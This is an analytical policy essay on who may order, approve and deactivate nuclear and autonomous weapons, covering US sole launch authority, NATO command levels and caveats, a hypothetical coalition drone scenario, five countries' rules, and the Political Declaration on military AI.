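The best argument for sole authority is that a president under attack has no time to find and persuade a second person. An enemy who knew that two officials had to agree might also try to kill one of them first. The second official would be hard to choose. The Secretary of Defense is appointed by the president, so he may be a weak check, but if he did refuse, an unelected official would be overruling the elected commander in chief. Knight-Boyle doubts that such a veto would be constitutional. She reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist.

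These arguments are much weaker when nobody is attacking. The Nuclear Posture Review stated that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation", and that US forces could withstand a first attack and still respond. *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat* (Drozdenko, 2022) complained that Biden could have used the review to end sole authority. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the President having sole authority to order a launch.

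Most of the bills in Congress deal with first use and leave the President free to retaliate:

- The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (H.R. 669 and S. 192) would require Congress to approve a first strike.
- The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act (H.R. 3564) would require the Secretary of Defense to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal.
- H.R. 8902 would make the Secretary notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.
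- H.R. 2603 and S. 1219 would make it US policy not to use nuclear weapons first.

Requiring a vote in Congress would be the strongest check, but it would work poorly during a war already under way, when a president might believe an enemy was about to launch. It could also raise constitutional problems, since Congress would be limiting how the commander in chief uses forces in a war. Notifying Congress would avoid these problems but, as with waivers for autonomous weapons, would leave the decision unchanged.

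As a compromise, Betts and Waxman would have the Secretary certify that an order is valid and the Attorney General certify that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". Knight-Boyle objects that officials could lose time arguing about whether those conditions existed, and that certification would in effect give unelected officials a veto. The first objection is serious, and a statute would have to define the exception carefully. The second is less convincing, because officers already must refuse an unlawful order. Certification would move the legal question from a duty officer to a cabinet member with lawyers, although a determined president could still replace that cabinet member.

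None of these bills seems likely to pass soon. Congress could more easily strengthen section 1638 by naming the tasks that people must perform, such as assessing a warning, receiving the President's order and turning the keys. It could also require that the officers who receive the order have the means to reach the President's advisers and the authority to pause a first strike while they do so. These changes would leave the decision with the President, but a future administration could no longer fulfill its pledge of human control with him as the only person involved.

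## Who may task and deactivate autonomous systems in NATO and coalition operations?

A US launch order passes down one country's chain of command. In a NATO operation, however, one country may own a drone, another country's general may assign its missions, and a third country may run the software it depends on. NATO, an alliance of 32 North American and European states, owns few weapons itself. Its members lend it forces for each operation, and each member sets its own conditions.

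### NATO's version of "governable"

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO kept all six in its revised AI strategy of July 2024, which also aims for "growing interoperability between all AI systems" in the alliance. Five of them resemble the US principles of 2020. The sixth, lawfulness, requires members to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, but it does not specify whose national law applies when several countries share a system.

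The principles leave members' existing obligations unchanged, so a country with stricter rules keeps them. Like the US principles, they cover weapons as well as office software.

NATO's governability principle closely follows the American one. The US wording below comes from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

| | US, "governable" | NATO, "governability" |
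|---|---|---|
| The basic duty | The department "will design and engineer" AI to fulfill its intended functions | Members and NATO will see that AI is "developed and used according to their intended functions" |
| People | Not mentioned | "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| Side effects | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | The same words |
| Stopping | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" |
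| Trigger | "unintended behavior" | The same, in British spelling |

NATO's version applies to users as well as designers. A commander who used a program built to sort photographs to choose targets would breach it, even if the engineers had done everything right. NATO's version also allows more ways to stop a system. Ordering a drone to return or limiting it to surveillance would count as a "step", which is sensible because a drone switched off in flight may crash into a house.

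NATO copied the American condition for deactivating a system, which is that the system shows unintended behavior. Neither text makes clear whose intention counts or names the person who may deactivate the system. Within one country's forces, the chain of command usually settles who may do so. A coalition has at least two chains of command, and their commanders may disagree.

### What countries lend to NATO

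Each country keeps full command of its forces, meaning authority over every aspect of their operations and administration. It gives NATO some authority over them through what *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes as a "conditional transfer of authority". The country sets the conditions, such as what NATO may use the forces for, and when and where. Once the North Atlantic Council, in which every member has a seat, has ordered the operation, the authority goes to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's top operational commander, who delegates it to commanders below him.

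A country can choose how much authority to transfer. The table lists full command and the four lower levels, which NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) defines in its lexicon. The definitions do not mention targets or recall, so the last two columns are inferences.

| Level | What the holder may do | New mission? | New target? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give any lawful order, including on discipline | Yes | Yes | Yes, and may take the forces home |
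| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy units and reassign forces | Yes | Yes | Yes, from any mission |
| Operational control | Direct forces in specific missions, usually limited by function, time or place | Only within those limits | Yes, within the mission | Yes, from the mission |
| Tactical command | Assign tasks that serve a mission set by a higher authority | No | Yes, if it serves that mission | Yes, from a task |
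| Tactical control | Direct movements needed for an assigned task | No | No | Can turn forces around, but not cancel the task |

SACEUR can use a unit anywhere in his area of operations if he has operational command of it. With operational control, he can use it only for the plan the Council approved, and he normally has to keep the unit together, partly because its components often depend on one another for supplies and support.

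A commander with operational control needs the contributing country's agreement to split a unit, but this rule is harder to apply to a drone swarm. If the commander sends the swarm to search a valley and its software divides it into three groups, that is presumably just a tactic. If she lends eight of the drones to an army brigade for a week, she has split the unit and needs the country's agreement. Software that moved drones between tasks automatically could split the unit without anyone deciding to.

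The terms can also mislead Americans, because operational control normally includes the authority to reorganize forces in US doctrine but not in NATO's. A control station setting called "operational control" would therefore need a label showing whether the US or NATO definition applies.

A NATO commander cannot delegate more authority than she received, and whoever delegates authority can change the conditions. In NATO's terms, a superior who takes authority back either "regains" it by intervening during the mission or "retains" it by waiting until the subordinate has finished.

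### Caveats and the red card

A caveat is a limit a country places on how NATO may use its forces. In 2007, for example, Germany sent Tornado jets to Afghanistan to take reconnaissance photographs but not to drop bombs. NATO's planners need to know about caveats in advance. When a country outside the alliance offers troops, its certification has to identify any caveats.

NATO recommends that countries send a national representative with every transfer of forces to the air commander, to enforce their caveats by vetoing missions or tasks where necessary. Officers call this person the "red card holder". The veto does not include the power to order a strike.

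The red card works best for planned strikes. The air headquarters normally issues its orders for 24 hours at a time, and staff review the targets in several meetings first, so the red card holder has time to compare them with her government's instructions. She has much less time when a target appears unexpectedly and the headquarters redirects aircraft that are already flying.

With an autonomous weapon, she may never see the target. She can approve a mission to destroy missile launchers, but the drone picks the launcher an hour later. To have any effect, her veto would have to cover the settings that the staff enters before launch. The doctrine lets her veto "missions/tasks", which is broad enough to include those settings. But she would need to understand the software well enough to know what they will do, and her government would have to write caveats more precise than "no attacks near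 towns" so that engineers could turn them into settings.

Countries also overrule NATO commanders without using a red card. In June 1999 Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, before NATO's forces arrived. General Wesley Clark, the American SACEUR, wanted the runways blocked to keep out Russian reinforcements. Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British commander on the ground, refused because he feared a clash with Russia, and the British government backed him. Jackson could telephone London about the order, but autonomous vehicles that accepted SACEUR's credentials would have driven onto the runway without that check.

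### Five levels of technical control

Whether an ally can send commands to a drone depends on the equipment. NATO's standard for this, STANAG 4586, lets one country's control station work with another country's uncrewed aircraft. According to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*, members ratified it in 2002. The most recent edition that GlobalSpec, a catalog of engineering standards, lists dates from April 2017. The standard defines five levels of interoperability:

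1. The station receives the drone's data indirectly, through somebody else.
2. It receives the data directly from the drone.
3. It also controls the payload, such as a camera.
4. It flies the drone, but cannot launch or land it.
5. It controls everything, including launch and recovery.

What a station can do at each of these levels may not match what its commander is authorized to do under the levels of command. An officer with only tactical control might sit at a Level 4 station that lets her send the drone to a new target, which she may not have the authority to do. Another might hold operational command but have only a Level 2 station, and so have to ask the drone owner's operators to carry out her orders. If the payload is a weapon, Level 3 could let one country aim it while another flies the aircraft.

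A station with Level 4 control can order a drone back towards its base, but someone with Level 5 control has to land it.

Levels 3 to 5 of the standard assume a plan under which people outside the drone's own unit may operate it. According to GlobalSpec's summary, the standard does not define that plan or the skill operators need. Allies have to agree on both separately. The levels measure how much of the drone a station controls, not how much the drone decides for itself.

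### Three countries and 24 drones

Suppose country A lends NATO a squadron of 24 autonomous drones to destroy missile launchers that are shelling an ally. A transfers operational control for 30 days, only for attacks south of a river, with a caveat against attacks within a kilometer of a town. The air commander is a general from country B. The drones' target-recognition software runs partly on board and partly in a data center in country C. The data center also sends the drones updates, including NATO's list of places its forces must not strike. C has not transferred anything to NATO.

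The general may task the squadron to hunt launchers anywhere south of the river, outside the towns. If a launcher appears in the next valley after the drones take off, her headquarters may redirect them, and she may let an officer aboard a radar aircraft do so. She may not send them across the river.

C's engineers have no authority to task the drones, but they could change what the drones attack by editing the software's list of target types, and the general cannot order them not to. NATO could give her "coordinating authority" over the work with C, which would let her require C's representatives to consult her but not compel them to agree. NATO already has this problem with satellites, whose owners keep control and set their own priorities. The doctrine warns that a commander may therefore not get the support she wants.

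Many more people can stop the drones than can task them:

- The general can call off the mission.
- SACEUR can regain the authority he delegated to her and call it off himself.
- A's red card holder can veto the mission before launch, or a new task during it.
- A's operators can use the stop command. If they do so against the general's orders, only A can discipline them.
- C can shut down its servers, because it controls its own data center.

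This arrangement makes an unlawful attack less likely, but it is bad for soldiers who rely on the drones. C's shutdown is also the least reliable way to stop the drones. They carry part of the software on board, so they might keep hunting with an old list of protected places that omits a field hospital set up that afternoon.

### Country A changes its mind

The drones take off at 20:00. At 21:00, after reports that an earlier mission killed civilians, A's government decides to leave the operation at once. By then 18 drones are in radio contact and the enemy is jamming the other six.

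Country A almost certainly has the right to withdraw, since it kept full command and attached conditions to the authority it transferred. But NATO's distinction between regaining and retaining authority applies to commanders within NATO, and the doctrine's section on authority has no matching procedure for a country that takes back its forces during a mission. The details therefore depend on what Country A and NATO agreed beforehand.

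The general's authority should end when A formally notifies NATO, not when its prime minister announces the decision on television. After that, much like the dismissed minister, she would have no authority but could still send the drones to new targets from her station until somebody removes its access.

If A's own operators are in control, they can turn the 18 drones around within minutes. If A gave B's staff a Level 4 station and kept no flight controls, A has to ask B's staff to send the drones back. Those staff work for a general who still wants the launchers destroyed, and A cannot discipline them if they delay.

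Nobody can call back the six jammed drones. NATO requires detailed planning for lost links, but the procedures are specific to each type of drone. If these six are designed to continue, they will keep hunting for targets until their time limit expires. Suppose one hits a bus at 21:20. Country A will argue that it had already withdrawn, and Country B that its general no longer had authority over the drone. NATO's principles require "clear human responsibility", but they do not specify which country's official bears it. Responsibility most plausibly lies with the people who launched the drones and set their limits at 20:00, when everyone still agreed.

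An immediate withdrawal could also get people killed if, for example, a company of infantry is crossing open ground because the general promised that the drones would deal with the launchers. To reduce this danger, A could agree that if it withdraws, its drones will stop attacking immediately but keep watching the area for an hour and warn the infantry of any launches. A should also keep a recall command that B's station cannot override, and limit how long a drone may hunt without contact. A thirty-minute limit would have brought the jammed drones home before the vote if they had lost contact soon after takeoff.

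A coalition outside NATO has to settle even more by negotiation, because it may have no standing headquarters or common council. NATO offers its air doctrine as a framework for such coalitions, but the partners can choose other terms. NATO members can also reject parts of the doctrine, and France has recorded that it will not implement a provision under which SACEUR would directly task nuclear-capable aircraft in nuclear operations.

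### Relying on an ally's technology

NATO's commanders already depend on software from particular members. In March 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the US company Palantir for SACEUR's command. The system combines data from many sources and helps staff officers follow a battle, plan operations and find targets. A headquarters that had got used to it would plan much more slowly without it, though losing it would not stop a drone in flight, because the system does not fire weapons.

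Shared air defense also raises a problem of speed. On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. NATO then started an operation called Eastern Sentry to strengthen defenses along its eastern border. Fighter pilots have time to ask for permission, but an automatic gun defending a base against fifty small drones must fire too quickly for anyone to ask or for a red card holder to object. NATO accepts that weapons may run in "automatic modes" with appropriate human-machine interaction. Each country therefore has to give or refuse consent for such weapons before the attack, when it agrees on what they may shoot at and over whose territory.

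European governments have become more worried that a supplier country might cut them off. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to pressure the Ukrainian government. Politicians in several European countries then asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighters they had bought. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program denied that the jets have a kill switch. Even without one, the jets need American software updates, threat data and spare parts.

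The existing texts offer little protection against this risk. NSPM-11's rule against supplier shut-offs covers only companies and adversaries, so if A copied it, the rule would not clearly apply to C, an allied government. NATO's strategy calls on members to protect their AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage", but it addresses threats from hostile states and groups, not an ally that stops providing a service.

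A could ask C to promise, say, 90 days' notice before ending the service. The promise would help in ordinary disputes, but C might break it in a serious one. A copy of the software on A's own servers would protect A better, if A had engineers who could run it and officials who could update the list of protected places. The copy would become outdated without C's help, but A could still finish a mission or bring its drones home safely.

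## How do other countries assign command over autonomous weapons?

In the NATO example, Country A's drones would still be subject to its national rules when sent abroad. Countries' rules differ on who approves an autonomous weapon, who orders its use, who can deactivate it, and whom or what the armed forces must obey. Britain and France have published enough to answer most of these questions. China, Russia and Israel have published much less about their autonomous weapons, although their laws are fairly clear about who commands their troops.

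### Britain

Britain's main text is a directive called JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers everything from personnel software to weapons and has no separate procedure for autonomous ones. Instead, officials rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the rating determines who must approve it:

- Critical or severe risk: the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases a minister.
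- Major risk: a body for the whole ministry, such as its investment committee.
- Moderate or minor risk: the organization running the project, such as the Army or Navy.

The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that adds an abort button and a strict time limit to a munition could therefore get a lower rating and a less senior approver, even though jamming might stop the button from working. In the United States, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on its type and intended use, regardless of how safe its builders think it is.

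JSP 936 gives special attention to AI "in kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks. But the wording does not make clear whether every such project must go to the ministry's AI policy unit or only those rated high risk.

Each major organization in the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that somebody has checked the AI. All of them had done so by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal. When a system passes from its developers to an operational unit, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Britain therefore has a named person responsible for a system throughout its life, whereas the American officials who approved a system may all have left their posts.

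These officers do not order attacks. That authority comes from ministers and passes through the military command, and the directive barely covers it. JSP 936 requires every project to state who is "ultimately responsible and accountable" for using the system in each agreed setting, but sets no minimum rank. According to *Supporting Resources*, a guide to the ministry's AI ethics, a second part of the directive is supposed to describe the officers' duties in more detail, but it is not available to the public.

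The British wording on deactivation is broader than the American "unintended behavior". JSP 936 requires the ministry to withdraw an operational system that behaves "outside the acceptable bounds (including on ethical grounds)" until somebody at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Another officer could argue that drones attacking a market on a colonel's orders had gone outside ethical bounds. But JSP 936 does not specify who must withdraw them, and the rule seems to be more about taking a faulty system out of service than stopping an attack in progress.

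This rule also depends on the ministry knowing what its weapons have done. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, officials could easily miss that a system had operated outside its limits.

### May British weapons choose their own targets?

In mid-2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose targets. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain needed the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required". He added that this did not contradict government policy, according to a Greek account of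 the interview, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026).

Carns has a point, because the written policy is looser than the principle in the newspaper report. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) allows this involvement to be either supervising the weapon in real time or only setting its limits beforehand. An officer could therefore satisfy the policy without seeing any target, as under the American standard. Making human involvement optional would still change the policy, since JSP 936 requires it "always".

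The published accounts describe a debate rather than a new rule. They also leave out who would decide that a machine may choose for itself, a decision that would matter more than most of the approvals in JSP 936. Parliament could question a minister who made that decision, but the public might never hear of it if a brigade commander did.

In January 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop tools for Asgard, a program to find and strike targets faster, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The contracts cover the "Decide" stage, between detecting a target and attacking it. JSP 936 expressly covers software that supports decisions, so these tools need approval even if they do not fire weapons. In the United States, much of the same software would fall outside Directive 3000.09.

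Faster targeting may also move decisions to lower ranks. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, recommends changing how armed forces delegate authority so they can act quickly on a large scale while keeping legal and ethical safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that the new government had "doubled down" on military AI.

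British soldiers must obey lawful commands, and disobeying one is an offence under the Armed Forces Act 2006. Army recruits also swear to obey the King, "his heirs and successors", and the officers set over them. In practice the oath binds them to a chain of command that ministers control, because the King does not direct operations himself.

### France

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but defines them very narrowly. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) reserves the term for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation, particularly its rules on attacking targets, beyond the limits commanders have set. It accepts "partially autonomous" weapons, which may identify and attack targets within those limits if they have safeguards against failure and misuse.

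A munition that seeks any tank of one model within a set area would therefore be autonomous in the United States but only partially autonomous in France. The Committee mentions exceptional cases in which commanders might accept a weapon overriding its specifications. A 2020 report from the French Assemblée nationale set the threshold much lower, at weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention in a changing environment. Under the heading "Ni Rambo, ni Terminator" ("Neither Rambo nor Terminator"), it insisted that every lethal system must fit into a chain of command.

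The Committee's opinion, including its 25 guidelines, is advice to the minister and does not bind the armed forces. According to ActuIA, a French news site on AI, the ministry promised to study the opinion when it received it, and condemned any attempt to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. The ban on these weapons is therefore government policy.

Under the French Defence Code, the head of each service decides whether to commission a new weapon, after asking for the opinion of the Chief of Defence Staff, France's top officer. This rule applies to all weapons. The Committee adds that lawyers should carry out a complete review whenever engineers give a lethal weapon the ability to make decisions.

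Each operation order then sets out who may open fire. The Committee's guidelines go further than any American text in explaining how this should work with autonomous weapons:

1. Commanders define the target, the limits of time and space, and the rules of engagement for each mission.
2. The weapon must not be able to leave these limits unless the chain of command intervenes.
3. In an emergency, the chain of command must explicitly approve any new limits.
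4. One weapon must not give another a mission outside the original limits without the same approval.
5. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it.

The fifth guideline is probably meant to stop the machine from making these decisions. Read literally, it would also stop an operator from canceling an attack on her own initiative when she saw refugees on the road, unless she counted as part of the chain of command. French military law supports letting her cancel, since it forbids superiors to give orders contrary to French or international law and forbids subordinates to carry them out. The guidelines would be better if they let any operator halt an attack and reserved only the choice of new targets for commanders.

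Besides an off switch, the Committee suggests designing weapons to destroy themselves when they lose contact with their commanders, and requiring orders to be confirmed "by two different means". The confirmation requirement would help against a dismissed minister whose password still worked, if the second confirmation came from somebody else.

French commanders act under the authority of the President and the government. The constitution makes the President head of the armed forces, but it gives the government the power to use them and makes the prime minister responsible for national defense. Between 1997 and 2002, the President, Jacques Chirac, and the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, came from rival parties. The Committee's formula does not settle which of them a commander should have obeyed if they had disagreed about a strike. Politicians and officers could have negotiated, but an autonomous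 weapon would have needed a rule, set in advance, for whose orders to follow.

The Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) has since written a broader opinion on military AI. The opinion's first principle concerns when France may use force at all.

### China

The People's Liberation Army answers to the Chinese Communist Party. The Party's constitution claims "absolute leadership" over it, and China's national defense law places the armed forces under the Party's leadership. New soldiers swear to obey the Party's leadership before they swear to serve the people or to follow orders.

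In China, command belongs to the Central Military Commission, which is formally two commissions, one of the Party and one of the state, normally with the same members. Under the "chairman responsibility system", the chairman commands all the armed forces and makes the final decision on every major military question. Xi Jinping has chaired the Party's commission since 2012. The Commission sends orders for operations to regional theater commands, which pass them to units.

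This looks like obedience to an office, but the office can be hard to identify. Xi became chairman of the Party's commission in November 2012, while his predecessor, Hu Jintao, chaired the state's commission until March 2013, so for four months the two commissions had different chairmen. Officers understood that the Party post mattered more, but someone would have had to program that priority into a weapon designed to obey "the chairman."

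A split within the Party is more dangerous. In May 1989 Zhao Ziyang, the Party's general secretary, opposed martial law in Beijing. Deng Xiaoping, whose only senior posts by then were as chairman of the two military commissions, supported it. A soldier who had sworn to follow the Party could not tell from his oath which of them to obey. Most of the army followed Deng, although General Xu Qinxian refused to. The chairman responsibility system now makes clear that soldiers must obey the chairman.

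China's leadership treats respect for the chairman's control of the military as a test of loyalty. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the Commission's senior vice chairman, and the army's newspaper accused him of seriously undermining the chairman responsibility system. Outsiders cannot verify the charge, but it shows that the leadership regards weakening that control as a grave offense.

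At lower levels, a military commander usually shares authority with a political commissar, and a Party committee decides important matters. In an emergency, the commanders may act first and report to the committee afterwards. The army's 2018 service regulations require a subordinate to carry out an order even if he thinks it does not fit the situation, though he may suggest a change. If he loses contact and the order has become impossible to carry out, he must act on his superior's general intent, much as an American lieutenant would. The passage contains no exception for unlawful orders.

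A Party leader who worries about another Xu might welcome autonomous weapons because they cannot refuse orders. But the Party also controls its army through commissars and Party cells, who teach soldiers loyalty and report disloyal officers, and a drone swarm has no soldiers to teach or to report on their commander. A commander with the right codes could turn a swarm against the leadership with far fewer accomplices than he would need to turn a brigade. The Party would then depend on the loyalty of programmers and whoever kept the codes, so it would presumably watch them closely. This is an inference from how the army works, because China has not published rules on how an autonomous weapon should check that an order has the Party's approval.

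China's diplomats have said more about stopping such weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, China listed five features of the weapons it was concerned about, including that nobody could terminate them once they had started and that they could learn and expand their own functions. In a 2022 paper, it called weapons with such features unacceptable and others acceptable if they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time.

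Many weapons fall between these two groups. Nobody can suspend a munition while the enemy is jamming its radio, so it does not seem to count as acceptable, but it may lack the other features of an unacceptable one. China itself bought Israel's Harpy drone in the 1990s. China's papers therefore reveal little about which weapons its army would field or which officer would approve them.

### Russia

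Russia's constitution makes the president supreme commander-in-chief. He directs the armed forces through the defense minister and the General Staff. Soldiers swear allegiance to the Russian Federation and promise to observe the constitution and obey their commanders. Under the criminal code, a soldier is not criminally liable for refusing an order he knows to be unlawful, but he can be punished if he knowingly carries it out and intentionally commits a crime. These provisions do not show how courts or commanders treat soldiers who refuse orders in the war against Ukraine.

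In 2022 Russia's defense ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which Russia described at the Geneva talks in 2023. The concept sets out general principles, such as compliance with international law and human responsibility for the weapons. It is much less specific than JSP 936 or Directive 3000.09, and Russia has not publicly identified an office that must approve an autonomous weapon before soldiers use it.

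Russia addressed deactivation most clearly in an earlier paper for the same talks, in 2019. It wrote that a human operator or a "higher-level control system" should be able to change how an autonomous weapon operates, including by switching it off. That higher-level system could be another machine. Russia also insisted that each state should decide what form human control takes.

The 2019 paper's definition of autonomous weapons excludes munitions, and so arguably excludes the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that destroys itself when it hits its target. Russia reportedly uses Lancets that can detect targets by themselves, but it is unclear how much people take part in the final decision, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The evidence on the V2U drone comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence, which has captured examples to study, but Ukraine is a party to the war. The evidence on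 these two weapons does not show who in the Russian army may authorize an autonomous attack.

In June 2023 fighters of the Wagner Group, a Russian private army, obeyed their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, instead of the state when he sent them towards Moscow. That August, two days after Prigozhin died in a plane crash, President Vladimir Putin ordered members of volunteer formations to swear an oath to the state. If a private army had its own autonomous weapons, the state would have to take over their codes and software as well as secure the fighters' loyalty, because an oath could influence only the fighters.

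### Israel

Israel's 1976 basic law on the army puts the army under the authority of the cabinet rather than a single commander-in-chief. The defense minister is in charge of the army on the cabinet's behalf, and the chief of the general staff, the army's highest officer, is subordinate to the minister.

Israel has also had a defense minister whose dismissal was in doubt. On 26 March 2023 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing Yoav Gallant. He never sent the formal letter, and two weeks later he said that Gallant, who had remained minister throughout, would stay. An administrator who canceled Gallant's access after the announcement would have locked out the lawful minister. When Netanyahu did dismiss him in November 2024, the decision took effect only after 48 hours, so canceling his access that evening would again have been too early.

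Israeli soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. The rule goes back to a massacre in October 1956, when border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab citizens of Israel. The victims were returning to the village of Kafr Qasim, unaware of a new curfew. The military court that convicted several of the police wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it. The test resembles the American one in Lieutenant Calley's case.

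Israel has argued at the Geneva talks that human judgment will always be part of using autonomous weapons, but that people can apply it at several stages, including design and planning. It has told other governments that its lawyers review new weapons. It has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear who approves such a weapon or who may switch one off during an attack.

The best-known accounts of Israeli practice come from journalists and concern software that helps people choose targets. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for comparing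 intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two accounts disagree more about what Lavender did than about the formal rules. An army's rules can require an independent examination that officers in practice finish in twenty seconds. In both accounts, people approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon.

Another press account concerns the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020. *The hyperwar is here* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) says that a machine gun programmed to recognize his face shot him and that no human pulled the trigger. But it also says that members of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, controlled the gun remotely. If they did, a person had chosen the target and the weapon was at most semi-autonomous. Either way, the army's chain of command would not have applied, because Mossad is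 not part of the army and answers to the prime minister.

### The five countries compared

| | Who approves | Who orders use | Who can deactivate | Whom or what forces must obey | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Depends on the risk rating, from one service up to a minister | Commanders under ministers, with no minimum rank in JSP 936 | The ministry must withdraw systems that go out of bounds, but no official is named | Lawful commands, under an oath to the monarch and successors | Good on approval, thin on use |
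| France | The head of the service, after consulting the top officer | Whoever the operation order names | The chain of command, if the armed forces follow the Committee's advice | The President and government, but not unlawful orders | Detailed, but the guidelines are only advice |
| China | Not public | The Commission's chairman and the commanders below him | Unnamed "humans", for weapons China calls acceptable | The Party and the chairman | Clear on loyalty, very thin on weapons |
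| Russia | Not public | The president and the commanders below him | An operator or a higher-level control system | The constitution and commanders, but not orders known to be unlawful | General principles and unclear battlefield reports |
| Israel | Not public, apart from a legal review | Commanders under the cabinet and defense minister | Not public | Commanders under the cabinet, but not manifestly unlawful orders | Clear on command; accounts of practice come from the press, and the army disputes some |

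## What do international declarations on military AI ask of senior officials?

Few countries have published rules as detailed as Britain's or France's, but many have endorsed joint declarations on military AI. The most specific is the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which is not legally binding. Paragraph C, the third of its ten measures, asks governments to have senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" how their armed forces develop and deploy AI "with high-consequence applications". The declaration covers military AI well beyond weapons, including software for intelligence, payroll and promotions.

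### Two versions in nine months

The State Department issued the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, lists its twelve practices. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal article, the department had announced no endorsements by October. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The version they endorsed was looser than the first in several places.

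| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials | Should oversee "all" AI with high-consequence applications | Should "effectively and appropriately" oversee such AI |
| Example of such AI | "weapon systems" | "such weapon systems" |
| Stopping a system | States "should design and engineer" the ability to disengage or deactivate it | States should have "appropriate safeguards", for example deactivation |
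| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No reference to human judgment |
| Exports | States should discuss how to apply the practices to AI they export | Not mentioned |

The revision also dropped a sentence on nuclear weapons. The order of events suggests that the department loosened the text to attract more governments, though its diplomats may have had other reasons.

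Without the word "all", a ministry could argue that some high-consequence program was too routine to need a senior official's attention. But "effectively" makes the measure stricter in one way, because an official who signed every file without reading it would arguably have satisfied the February text but would not satisfy the November one.

The change on deactivation is larger, because the ability to deactivate a system went from a requirement to an example of a safeguard. A government could now field a munition that nobody can recall and rely on a short time limit instead. That may be reasonable where the enemy is jamming the radio, since a stop command would not get through anyway. Both versions apply only to "unintended behavior", so, like the American "governable" principle, they do not clearly cover a system that does exactly what a lawbreaking commander wants.

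### What do "senior", "oversee" and "high-consequence" mean?

The declaration does not define any of these words. The best guide to them is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary by a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration and by an Army law-of-war specialist. They write that officials must go beyond general oversight of the armed forces and oversee AI "more specifically and particularly". Their example is the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

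By the American example, "senior" would mean an under secretary or the country's second-highest officer, and oversight would include the power to refuse approval. But other states do not have to follow it. In a small air force, the colonel in charge of drones might count as senior, and reading a quarterly report might count as oversight. Steene and Jenks quote a description of the declaration according to which high-consequence applications "undergo senior-level review", a stronger commitment than anything in paragraph C itself.

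Steene and Jenks also point out that paragraph C covers development and deployment "but not use". Other paragraphs address use by calling for legal reviews, appropriate care and training. Only paragraph G mentions people who "approve the use" of military AI, and it requires them to understand the system but doesn't specify a rank. A well-trained sergeant could therefore approve an attack by an autonomous weapon without departing from the declaration. Directive 3000.09 also doesn't specify a rank for people who approve use.

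The only example given for "high-consequence" is weapons, and the word "such" in the November text may limit the example to particular weapons. A later text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has a more useful list of "high impact applications", which includes AI-enabled weapons, software that supports combat decisions, and AI in cyber, electronic and information operations.

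Promotion software is not on that list, although it could affect who controls an army. The declaration asks states to minimize only "unintended" bias because, Steene and Jenks explain, a military might deliberately bias such software, for instance to promote more air defense officers. If a president secretly had the software favor officers who were personally loyal to him, that bias would be intended, so the measure would not apply.

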